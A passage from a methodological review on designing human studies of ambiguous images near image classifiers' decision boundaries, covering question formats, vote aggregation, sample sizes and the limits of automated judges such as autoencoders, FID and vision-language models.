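| "Select every digit you recognise, or none" | 30 only "4", 20 only "9", 30 both, 20 none | Nothing, if the researchers publish the combinations. |

The two-way question makes the figure look almost perfectly ambiguous, but it would do the same for a picture of static. The yes/no question makes the figure look like a slightly degraded 4. Only the last question shows what people saw, and only if the researchers report which digits each person ticked. Separate totals of 60% for "4" and 50% for "9" would not show how many people ticked both.

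With yes/no questions, a person may also accept a suggested label without considering others. ImageNet's original labels came from people who checked one proposed label per photograph. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) relabelled 10,000 of those photographs by collecting a short list of plausible labels for each, then having people choose one label for each distinct object. A short list makes the task manageable when there are 1,000 classes. Labelling each object separately would also help with house numbers that contain two digits.

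The order of the options also matters. If undecided people tend to click the first button, and "4" always comes first, the results will overstate how often people see a 4. Shuffling the buttons turns this bias into random noise, which averages out with more answers.

### The case for "cannot tell"

*The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) covers experiments in which people compare two stimuli, such as judging which has the higher contrast. In the model, people choose a stimulus only when they perceive a large enough difference in its favor, and are otherwise undecided. A forced choice makes undecided people guess, so their guessing habits affect the result.

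The same arithmetic applies to the figure between 4 and 9. If s is the share of people who clearly see a 9, u the share who are undecided and g the chance that an undecided person guesses "9", then

share answering "9" = s + g·u.

Here s is 20%, and u, the undecided share, is 50%, which includes people who see both digits and people who see neither. If undecided people guess evenly, 45% of all participants answer "9". If they guess "9" 80% of the time, the figure is 60%, and if they guess it 20% of the time, the figure is 30%. The majority answer changes even though nobody sees anything different. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana recommend offering undecided people a third answer, an option widely used by early experimenters such as Gustav Fechner, a nineteenth-century founder of psychophysics.

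Researchers disagree about whether people have a separate state of indecision. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* compares the indecision model with a simpler one in which people always lean one way. The simpler model fitted better in 18 of 19 sets of two-way choices, after a penalty for the indecision model's extra parameters. If people always lean one way, a "cannot tell" button records how sure they want to be before they choose. When they press it would then depend on the instructions, so every participant needs the same ones, preferably with examples of when to press it.

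The case for an opt-out is much stronger for invalid images. Borji's five-person pilot with distorted CIFAR-10 pictures shows why. The table gives the number of answers, calculated from his published percentages. Distortion size is the Euclidean length of the distortion, with colour values between 0 and 1.

| Size of distortion | Right class | Another class | "Cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 3 | 3 |
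| 5 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 12 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

A distortion of 12 made the dogs unrecognisable. Of 23 answers, 18 were "cannot tell" and only three (13%) named a wrong class. If there had been no "cannot tell" button and those 18 answers had been guesses spread evenly over the ten classes, about 19 of the 23 (83%) would have named a wrong class. A reader could easily have concluded that the distortion turned dogs into other things.

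The numbers are small, but the button's effect is too large to depend on a few answers. Borji's published table doesn't show which wrong classes people chose, so the five wrong answers at a distortion of 8 could reflect a consistent second reading or unrelated guesses.

With a single "cannot tell" button for boundary images, someone torn between 4 and 9 can give the same answer as someone who sees only a smear. A button labelled "other / cannot tell" also includes people who clearly see something that isn't on the list. Separate buttons for "more than one of these", "something else" and "nothing I can recognise" would distinguish these three groups.

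### What a majority vote hides

Researchers can collect good answers and then discard most of the information when they summarise them. In *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*, Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues (2023) tested ScoreAG, which steers a diffusion model to create new images, or alter existing ones, so that a classifier mislabels them. They asked 60 people to label 200 CIFAR-10-style images, with an "Other / I don't know" option, and gave each image the label that most people chose.

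| 50 images of each kind | Classifier correct | Majority label correct |
|---|---|---|
| Real, unaltered | 98% | 100% |
| Real, altered by ScoreAG | 2% | 94% |
| Generated without steering | 94% | 94% |
| Generated with steering | 0% | 70% |

Kollovieh and colleagues describe the 94% for altered pictures as almost perfect preservation of meaning. This figure means that the original class won the vote for 47 of 50 pictures. A picture of a dog counts as preserved whether all 60 people call it a dog or 31 call it a dog and 29 call it a cat. Even if the original class got more than half the votes for each picture it won, the average share of people choosing it across all 50 could be anywhere from about 49% to 97%. At the lower end, most of the images would be ambiguous.

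The 15 steered images that failed the vote are just as hard to interpret. If most people saw the classifier's label in them, the classifier was right. If most chose "Other / I don't know", the images were probably invalid. A 25–25 split between two classes, with ten other answers, would suggest real ambiguity.

Majority voting is reasonable if the only aim is to give each image one label. But 60 answers per image is unusually rich data, and publishing the vote counts would have let readers check all of these cases.

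### How people see the image

A classifier and a person rarely receive a picture in the same form. An MNIST digit is only 28 pixels wide, so a website has to enlarge it. If the browser repeats each pixel, the digit looks like a grid of squares. If it smooths between pixels, the edges blur, and the narrow gap that distinguishes a 4 from a 9 may seem to close. Someone holding a phone at arm's length will see fewer of these details than someone at a large monitor. In the duck–rabbit experiment, Hu and colleagues let people use their own devices, including phones, which was convenient but may have added differences between participants that came from their devices rather than the images.

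Cropping can also give people information that the network lacks, if they see the uncropped image. Reznik and colleagues enlarged their generated images from 128 to 256 pixels per side, then gave the classifiers only the central 224-pixel square. This crop removes nearly a quarter of the image's area. In a study with this kind of preprocessing, people should see the cropped images, all enlarged by the same method to the same size on screen.

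Time limits affect the kind of judgement people make. A brief flash tests their first impression, and some errors will come from details they had no time to notice. With unlimited time, they can look for a second reading they would otherwise have missed. Either approach is valid, but a study should use the same time limit for boundary images and originals. Running both conditions would show whether an image looks ambiguous at first sight, after inspection, or both.

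Researchers can also change the result by deleting slow answers, because people tend to take longest over difficult images. Hu and colleagues dropped answers that took less than 150 milliseconds or more than five seconds. This removed fewer than 3% of each person's 300 answers, so it probably made little difference. A shorter time limit could have removed mostly answers about ambiguous images.

The order of the images may also bias the results. Someone who has just seen a clear 4 may recognise it in the altered version. Kollovieh and colleagues prevented this by showing all the adversarial images before the unaltered ones. But participants then had more practice by the time they judged the unaltered images, which could explain part of the difference between the two sets. Borji's design is better because no participant sees two versions of the same starting picture, and unaltered pictures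 appear throughout the session.

### When people don't know the classes

Almost everyone can recognize a 4, but fewer people can tell a tiger shark from a great white. Suppose 35% of people call an ordinary photograph of a tiger shark a great white. If 40% say the same about a boundary image, the generator has added only five percentage points to the existing confusion.

Weißl and colleagues showed participants example images of each class before the test. This helps, but a few examples don't give someone expert knowledge of sharks. The attention check also asked participants to pick a named class from reference images. In the ImageNet survey, an attentive person who didn't know what an electric ray looks like could have failed this check, depending on the class they had to find.

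Kollovieh and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because larger datasets contain classes that only experts can distinguish. Researchers who need such classes can mix in ordinary photographs of each class and report how often people confuse the classes. They can then drop pairs of classes that people confuse even in good photographs, or recruit people who know the subject.

### Whose answers count

Careless participants can make a clear image appear ambiguous. Suppose 20 attentive people all call a digit a 4, and ten others click "4" or "9" at random. About five of the 30 answers will be "9", or 17%, which is enough to class the image as ambiguous if the threshold is 10%.

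Attention checks are meant to catch inattentive participants, but the share they exclude varies widely between studies. Reznik and colleagues excluded 4 of 64 people, Weißl and colleagues lost about a third, and Wei's digit experiment lost 154 of 400. When Weißl and colleagues ran a second survey to choose settings for HyNeA, 28% of the responses were invalid. Exclusions on this scale may be necessary, but they can let researchers change the result substantially if they choose the exclusion rule after seeing the answers.

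The accuracy cut-off for keeping participants has to suit the images. People in Borji's pilot got only 85% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures right, so a 90% cut-off could have excluded people who were doing their best. Borji set it at 55%, and all five participants passed.

Reznik and colleagues set their rule in a pilot and then applied it unchanged. It combined four warning signs: answers in under a second, mistakes on five obvious photographs, more than five identical answers in a row, and different answers to a repeated image.

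The last sign, giving different answers to the same image, suits their study but would be risky in a search for ambiguity. Someone who sees both a 4 and a 9 may well answer "4" the first time and "9" the second. Excluding them would remove some of the best evidence that an image is ambiguous and make the remaining group look more certain than people in general. Checking for consistency on clear images is safer.

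Another approach is to keep every rater and publish enough detail for readers to judge. *Plausible Is Not Proven* (2026), a study of explanations for errors in depth estimation, lists the background and speed of each of its five raters, how often they chose "other / cannot tell", and how well they agreed with a reference on 20 practice items. The main analysis included all five, although one was an author and another worked quickly and gave every item medium confidence. With so few raters, a reader can check whether the conclusion depends on any one of them.

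### Which images people get to judge

A generator may produce thousands of images, but people see perhaps a hundred of them, so the result depends on how those images are chosen. If one image in ten looks like two digits and the researchers show only the ten most striking out of 100, all ten may look ambiguous. Participants' answers would be accurate for those ten images but would overstate how often the generator produces ambiguous ones.

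Automatic filters can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. For the steered images that ScoreAG created from scratch, Kollovieh and colleagues kept only those that the classifier assigned to a class other than the intended one. Suppose a model generates 1,000 "horses", of which 30 look like deer, and the classifier labels those 30 as deer and mislabels 20 of the real-looking horses. The filter keeps all 50 images, although the classifier was right about 30 of them. It thus raises the share of deer-like images from 3% of those generated to 60% of those shown to people.

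Researchers can avoid selection bias by drawing survey images at random from all those that met the generator's success criterion. They should also report how many images the generator produced and how many each filter removed. If they want to cover every pair of classes, they can draw at random within each pair. They can still print their favourite examples, as long as those don't determine which images enter the survey.

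The people giving answers also shouldn't know what result the researchers want. *VisionQ* (2026) describes a blinded test of published comparisons between computer vision methods. Two raters answered 126 questions without seeing the methods' names or the original researchers' claims. They could answer "cannot tell". When a reference image existed, they then saw it on a second screen and answered the question again. Boundary studies could copy this procedure. The first answer would show what people see in the image alone, and the second whether they notice any change from the original.

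### Ordinary images divide people too

A split vote means little without knowing how people answer for ordinary images, even if the questions are good and the participants careful. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues measured this for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). To build their dataset, CIFAR-10H, they had 2,571 people each sort 200 images into the ten classes, with the labels in shuffled positions and no time limit. After removing 14 people who scored below 75% on obvious images used as attention checks, they had 511,400 answers, or about 51 per image.

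People agreed about most of the images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) uses their answers to give each image an uncertainty score, which is low when people clearly favour its original label. More than 80% of the images scored below 0.1. People disagreed more noticeably about the rest, up to 2,000 images, even though none of them were generated. As classifiers became more accurate, a growing share of their remaining errors fell on images with high scores, so some of the errors counted on ordinary test images are on images that people also disagree about.

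This disagreement reflects more than carelessness. Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of classifier on either the full spread of human answers or single labels. Using the full spread raised average accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images from 83.5% to 84.5%, and by two points on pictures less like the training data. Random clicks would be unlikely to help a classifier recognise new images.

A boundary image therefore needs several comparisons, each of which removes a different explanation for a split vote:

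| Comparison image | What it controls for |
|---|---|
| The unaltered original | Some images divide people before any search begins. |
| The original, blurred to match the boundary image | Loss of detail makes people less sure. |
| An image generated well away from any boundary | The generative model makes odd-looking images. |

Suppose 40% of people see a 9 in the boundary image, compared with 3% for the original 4, 8% for its blurred copy and 5% for a 4 that the model generated away from the boundary. Moving the image toward the boundary is then the best explanation for most of the "9" answers. If 38% instead see a 9 in the blurred copy, the search confuses people little more than a blur filter does.

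Kollovieh and colleagues compared steered images with real pictures and with images generated without steering, which makes their results more informative than a single percentage. The majority label was correct for every real picture, 94% of the unsteered images and 70% of the steered ones. Generation alone therefore lowered accuracy by six points, and accuracy was a further 24 points lower for the steered images. Part of that further drop could be due to their filter, which kept only images the classifier mislabelled. Applying the same filter to the unsteered images would have helped to measure how much.

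Images with random noise as large as the distortion are another useful control. In Borji's pilot, people recognised 63% of the pictures with a distortion of 5 and 50% of those with equally large random noise. The difference could easily be due to chance, because there were only 19 answers for the distorted pictures.

### How many answers are enough?

Suppose nine of 20 people call a boundary image a 9. The observed share is 45%, but another 20 people could easily give a different number. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is

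(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share, n is the number of people and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.45 and n = 20, it runs from about 26% to 66%. The digit could look like a 9 to a quarter of people or to two-thirds of them. With 45 answers out of 100, the interval narrows to about 36–55%.

The interval is wide even when everyone agrees. If none of 20 people choose "9", the upper limit is still 16%, so 20 answers can't rule out that a tenth of the population would see a 9.

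It is tempting to solve this by pooling the answers to many images, but answers to the same image aren't independent. If the first few people see a 4, the next person probably will too. Let ρ be the correlation between two people's answers to the same image, and m the number of people per image. The answers then carry about as much information about the generator's average as

n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

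independent answers. With ten images, 20 people per image and a correlation of 0.3, this is 200/6.7, or about 30. An analysis that treats the 200 answers as independent would make the margin of error about 2.6 times too small.

More people add surprisingly little in this case, whereas more images help a great deal:

| Images | People per image | Answers | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
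| 10 | 20 | 200 | 30 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 33 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 105 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 149 |

Four people per image are too few to show whether a particular image is ambiguous. Researchers need many images to estimate a generator's average, and many people per image to describe individual images. Most researchers who run boundary studies want to do both.

The experiment by Reznik and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. Each network was a target for 504 images, which received 5,040 answers. If these answers had been independent, the margin of error for a network's agreement with people would have been about 1.4 percentage points. Reznik and colleagues used a bootstrap, repeatedly redrawing both the participants and the images at random and recalculating the result. Their margin was about four points, the same as for 600 independent answers.

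Boundary pairs need even more data, because the two images are so similar. For two points 2% apart on the path from 4 to 9, the example curve used earlier put the share of "9" answers at 35% and 45%. The number of independent answers needed for each image is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

A study needs around 400 answers on each side of the boundary to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 35% and 45% at the usual 5% significance level. The calculation gives about 373, and a standard correction for counts raises this to about 395.

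A study with 20 answers on each side of the point where the network's label flips would miss a small difference in people's answers about nine times out of ten. Finding no significant difference in such a study is therefore almost no evidence that people see the two images alike. To detect a small difference, researchers can combine many pairs, comparing each image with its own partner, or show images from further apart on the path and fit a curve to the answers.

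### Why low agreement has several meanings

Many studies report Fleiss' κ, which measures how much more often people agree than they would by chance. Weissl and colleagues note that a low κ may mean poor answers or images that people can't interpret. In a boundary study, it may also mean that the generator has succeeded. If every image looks equally like a 4 and a 9, people will agree no more often than chance predicts, so κ will be close to zero.

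Showing some images twice helps distinguish these explanations. The table shows four hypothetical cases in which people choose among ten digits and every boundary image in a set has the same problem. In all four, κ is about zero for the boundary images.

| Reason for the disagreement | Same answer when a boundary image returns | Same answer when a clear image returns |
|---|---|---|
| People click at random | 10% | 10% |
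| The images show nothing recognisable, so people guess | 10% | Nearly 100% |
| Each person sees both a 4 and a 9 | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| Half the people firmly see a 4, and half a 9 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

People who see an image twice may repeat the answer they remember, or use a fixed guess such as "8" for anything unclear. Either would make them look more certain than they are. Reznik and colleagues put 30 repeated images at the end of each session and left them out of the main results. A longer gap, or a second session on another day, would reduce the effect of memory further.

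κ can also be low when people agree almost all the time. Suppose 95% of all answers to "Is this a 4?" are "yes". Two people would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so if they actually agree 91% of the time, κ is only 0.05. The images may all be clear 4s with an occasional slip. One κ for a whole study therefore says little about ambiguity unless the answers to each image accompany it.

### A design that would support the inference

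A study of about 250 people could avoid most of these problems without being unusually expensive. It would collect 15,000 main answers, about 3% of the number in CIFAR-10H.

1. **Draw the images at random.** Take 60 boundary pairs from everything the generator counted as a success, spread over the class pairs of interest. Report how many images each filter removed.
2. **Include both sides and the controls.** For each pair, use the two boundary images, the unaltered original, a blurred copy of the original and an image of the source class generated away from the boundary. This makes 300 images. If the generator creates its own starting image, that image replaces the original, and an ordinary dataset image of the same class joins the set.
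3. **Keep people blind to the purpose of each image.** Each person sees one randomly chosen version from each of the 60 sets, in random order, without any labels from the classifier or the generator. Every image then receives about 50 answers.
4. **Ask two questions.** First, people select every class the image could show, or choose "something else" or "nothing I can recognise". Those who selected several classes then pick the best one. The first answer shows whether a person sees two classes, and the second allows a direct comparison with the network's single label.
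5. **Add clear images and repeats.** Use the clear images to exclude careless people, under a rule fixed in a pilot. Use repeated boundary images only to study uncertainty, never to exclude anyone.
6. **Set the thresholds before collecting answers.** One possible rule calls an image ambiguous if at least ten of its 50 viewers select each of the two intended classes, at least 40 select one or both, and the target class gets clearly more selections than in the blurred original. With ten of 50, the 95% interval starts at about 11%, so the rule excludes images in which hardly anyone sees the second class.
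7. **Publish the answers to every image.** Give the count for each combination of classes, beside the network's probabilities for the same image. Calculate the margins of error by redrawing both people and sets of images.

If this study found that boundary images pass the rule much more often than the generated controls, people would be seeing two classes near the network's boundary. If most people saw the same clear class on both sides, the network would have changed its answer without good reason. Sixty pairs with 50 answers per image give 3,000 answers on each side of the boundary. That should be enough to detect an average change of ten percentage points between the sides, but not to measure the change for any single pair.

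## Automated substitutes for human evaluators

Good human data quickly becomes expensive. Weissl and colleagues paid about $2 for each completed survey of 23 questions, or roughly nine cents a question. At that rate, 50 answers to each of 10,000 generated images would cost around $43,000. Some classes also require knowledge that most paid participants lack, such as how to tell two kinds of shark apart. Researchers have therefore looked for programs that could do some or all of the judging.

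### Can an autoencoder recognise a valid image?

Riccio and Tonella compared their human evaluators' answers with those of two automated validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a variational autoencoder trained on the same images as the classifier. The autoencoder reconstructs familiar images accurately and tends to make larger errors on images unlike its training data, so its reconstruction error is a rough measure of how unusual an image is.

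DAIV (Distribution-Aware Input Validation) also needs an anomaly set, a collection of images that clearly don't belong to the task. For MNIST, Riccio and Tonella used the clothing images in FashionMNIST. The program gives each digit and clothing image a reconstruction score, tries many thresholds, and keeps the one that best separates the two groups. A generated image on the clothing side of the threshold counts as invalid. Because the threshold is chosen to separate digits from clothing, it may be poor at separating legible digits from illegible ones.

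SelfOracle, originally designed for self-driving cars, sets its threshold without an anomaly set. It fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the reconstruction errors on the training images. The tester picks an acceptable false-alarm rate, and the fitted curve gives the matching threshold. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01%, so SelfOracle should reject about one ordinary image in 10,000.

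On average, the validators agreed with people on 78% of images. A rule that accepted every image would have agreed with people about 88% of the time, averaged the same way, because people accepted most of the images.

The published counts show where the validators failed. The table covers only images on which both human assessors agreed about validity.

| Images | Valid to people | Of these, rejected by DAIV / SelfOracle | Invalid to people | Of these, rejected by DAIV / SelfOracle |
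|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 459 | 138 / 60 | 19 | 0 / 0 |
| SVHN, without DeepJanus | 250 | 32 / 1 | 40 | 10 / 0 |
| SVHN, DeepJanus only | 46 | 46 / 46 | 30 | 30 / 29 |
| ImageNet | 64 | 0 / 0 | 6 | 0 / 0 |

SelfOracle caught invalid images only among DeepJanus's house numbers. It rejected all but one of these 76 images, although people could still read 46 of them. DeepJanus draws the numbers in black and white, unlike the colour photographs in SVHN, so both validators were probably reacting to the style.

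On MNIST, most of the images the validators wrongly rejected came from DeepXplore and DLFuzz, which can turn the black background grey. On ImageNet, the validators instead wrongly accepted images, because their autoencoders had learned so many small visual features that they could reconstruct almost anything, including SINVAD's jumbles of unrelated parts.

Even a perfect validity score wouldn't detect ambiguity, because a clear 4, a clear 9 and a neat figure halfway between them can all have a low reconstruction error. Both validators accepted all 100 of SINVAD's house-number images, although people still saw the original digit in few of them.

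### Asking people only about doubtful images

Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, kept people involved but tried to ask them fewer questions. Their program, HiL-TV, compares each altered image with its original using 13 measures, including pixel distance, structural similarity and an autoencoder's reconstruction error. A small classifier learns from these 13 numbers whether people would accept the alteration. The program then works in a loop:

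1. It trains the classifier on a batch of image pairs that people have already judged.
2. It accepts the classifier's verdict on every remaining pair where its confidence reaches a chosen threshold.
3. It picks some of the other pairs at random and asks a person about them.
4. It retrains the classifier with the new answers and repeats the process until no pairs remain.

Ghobari and colleagues tested HiL-TV on photographs of power-grid equipment with added rain, fog or snow, and on altered CIFAR-10 pictures. Their accuracy figures cover the whole dataset, including the images assigned to human checkers. They took the human answers from the answer key, so every checked image counted as correct and all the errors are among the remaining images. The program's accuracy on those remaining images can therefore be calculated.

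| Dataset | Overall accuracy | Checked by people | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | 96% | 19.5% | 95.0% |
| Power grid | 99% | 43% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 48.8% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 82.1% | 94.4% |

The saving is large for the power-grid photographs and modest for CIFAR-10, where the program did less than a fifth of the work at 99% accuracy. These are the best results from 720 combinations of settings per dataset, so a new user should expect somewhat worse results. An earlier thesis on the method, *An Active Learning Approach for Automated Validation of Image-based Test Inputs* (Ghobari, 2024), reports similar savings at 96% accuracy.

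HiL-TV still did much better than a threshold on an autoencoder's error. With the same number of human labels, using all 13 measures raised accuracy by 15% on average, and the question loop added another 7.5%.

Neither dataset tests how HiL-TV handles ambiguity. For the power-grid photographs, Ghobari and colleagues discarded the roughly 13% of images on which their two labellers disagreed. For CIFAR-10, they took a majority vote on whether each picture showed a car, so a cat that had come to look like a dog would still count as valid because neither is a car.

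The loop could help with boundary images if people answered a better question, but each selected image would need dozens of answers to show whether people disagree about it. Even if the program sent only a fifth of 10,000 images to 50 people each, the study would need 100,000 answers.

### Why FID can't identify an ambiguous image

Weissl and colleagues needed realism scores for many settings of HyNeA, their diffusion-based generator, and looked for a measure that didn't require people. They chose FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A standard image network converts every picture into a list of features. FID then compares the averages μ and the covariances Σ of the two sets:

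FID = |μᵣ − μ_g|² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½).

The subscripts r and g stand for real and generated, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A lower FID means the two sets have more similar features.

People rated HyNeA's ImageNet images at nine learning rates, which control how strongly each search step changes the generator. Weissl and colleagues reversed the human scale so that lower meant better, as it does for FID, and found a rank correlation of 0.82 between the two. If they calculated this from one point per learning rate, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.96. High learning rates visibly damage the images, so many other measures of damage would probably correlate with the ratings too.

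Weissl and colleagues sensibly used FID to choose learning rates for faces and driving scenes. But FID can't replace asking human evaluators which class an image shows, because its formula doesn't include class labels. If a generator turned every 4 in a balanced set of 4s and 9s into a perfect 9, and every 9 into a perfect 4, FID could be close to zero even though every recorded label was wrong.

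FID also describes whole sets of images. A single image has no covariance, and a few images that could be read as either 4 or 9 would barely change the average of a large set of clear digits.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can answer a written question about a picture, so a tester could give it the same questionnaire as a person. Weißl and colleagues suggest using large language models as judges to supplement human answers on complex datasets, after their participants struggled with Mimicry's ImageNet images. Such a model may be able to name more kinds of shark than most participants can, and it can answer thousands of questions cheaply.

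How well automated judges agree with people depends on the model and the question. In *Order Is Not Layout* (2026), experts and four candidate judges labelled the same 2,400 outputs from image generators. The judges' agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance, ranged from 0.47 to 0.81. The best judge in *VisionQ* reached 68.6% agreement with experts on comparisons between computer vision methods, against 32.2% by chance. Agreement on one task is therefore weak evidence of whether the same model can judge digits that are ambiguous between 4 and 9.

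Current models still make mistakes on simple pictures. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer correctly every time, across repeated tries and closely related questions, their average fell to 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the benchmark, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

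Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly, so these error rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary pictures. But boundary images are not ordinary pictures either, and a judge that changes its answer between tries could make a clear digit look ambiguous. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions that people find easy, also reports consistent weaknesses in models' visual perception.

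Models can also choose a label when none fits. *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (2025) found that they often failed to answer "None" for photographs that matched no suggested label. On CIFAR-10, one model favoured "bird" and "cat", and another greatly overused "horse". A judge with these biases would confidently assign labels such as "cat" to some invalid images. The models are from an earlier generation, but any new judge still needs to be tested for this on pictures of static and of objects outside the label list.

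### One reading of a duck–rabbit

Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of automated judges on ambiguous pictures in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* They showed five related vision-language models the duck–rabbit drawing, along with generated images that change from one animal to the other when rotated, and asked the models to list every animal in the picture.

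Even near the angle where its preferred animal changed, the model examined most closely gave only about 10% of its probability to answers that named more than one animal. It was able to name two, since such answers received at least 98% when a duck and a rabbit stood side by side. But it mostly treated the ambiguous figure as one object and nearly always left out the other reading.

The probabilities behind the answer were more informative than the answer itself. As Takatsuki and colleagues rotated the picture, probability moved from "bird" to "rabbit", much as people's answers change along a series. A tester could record these probabilities instead of only the final word, but they would be useful only if they matched the shares of people who give each answer.

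Hints also changed the answer. Adding "It starts with 'r'" to the question made "rabbit" much more likely, but had almost no effect when the picture plainly showed only a duck. A judge should therefore get a neutral question. Checking which answers change with a hint might also be a way to find ambiguous images, but they would be ambiguous to the model and not necessarily to people.

### Can a model predict how people will divide?

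*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) asked five people whether a statement followed from a caption, and later whether it followed from the photograph the caption described. It put the same questions to 13 vision-language models. The models matched the spread of human answers less well for photographs than for captions, and their uncertainty was only weakly related to people's.

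Asking an automated judge how confident it is may not help much, because even people's confidence is an imperfect guide to whether they disagree. When the five people split three to two over a photograph, their average confidence was still 4.8 out of 6, compared with 5.4 when they all agreed.

A panel of several networks can also miss human disagreement. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared eight image classifiers with the human answers in CIFAR-10H. On 50.4% of the images, all eight gave the same label although people disagreed.

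That figure overstates the problem, because one dissenting answer among about 51 was enough to count as disagreement. If people clicked the wrong button just 1% of the time, about 40% of perfectly clear images would count as showing disagreement. The rank correlation between a single network's uncertainty and human disagreement is better evidence, and it ranged from 0.24 to 0.55 across CIFAR-10H and a set of facial expressions. The networks' uncertainty therefore partly predicts which images people disagree about, but not well enough to replace their answers.

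### When the judge shares the network's mistakes

Choosing a judge is especially hard when the images come from a boundary search, because the search looks for images that exploit the tested network's weaknesses. Suppose it turns 100 images labelled 4 into images that the network labels 9. If people still see a 4 in 60 of them and see a 9 in the other 40, the network is wrong about those 60.

A judge that gives the wrong digit 10% of the time, regardless of the image, would call 54 of the 60 images that are still 4s a 4, along with four of the 40 that became 9s. It would therefore report 58 errors, close to the true 60. Another judge might be just as accurate on ordinary digits but share the network's weakness on half of the 60. If it made no other mistakes, it would report only 30 errors and count the other 70 images as real 9s. If the tested network were used as the judge, it would report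 no errors.

Researchers sometimes reduce this risk with a judge from another developer. In *VRIQ* (2026), GPT-5.2 both drafted reference descriptions of puzzles and judged other models' descriptions, so a Claude model served as a second judge in case GPT-5.2 favoured descriptions like its own. This helps, but different networks can still learn the same mistakes from similar data. Reznik and colleagues found that people agreed with each other more often than robust classifiers agreed with them, even when the search hadn't targeted those classifiers.

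The judge's score shouldn't be a generator's search target either, unless people check the results. The search would favor any image that scores well, including images that do so for the wrong reasons, just as Nguyen and colleagues kept finding new patterns that fooled their retrained networks.

To test an automated judge properly, researchers need human answers to a random sample of the generated images, including those the judge would discard. They should report the judge's agreement with people separately for images where people reject the network's label, accept it or are divided, because a high overall κ could come from the easy cases.

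Training an automated judge on the full distribution of human answers looks more promising than using one trained on single labels. This worked well for Wei and colleagues with VGG, but they trained VGG on digits generated in the same way as the test digits. A judge for a new generator would therefore need new human answers for both training and testing.
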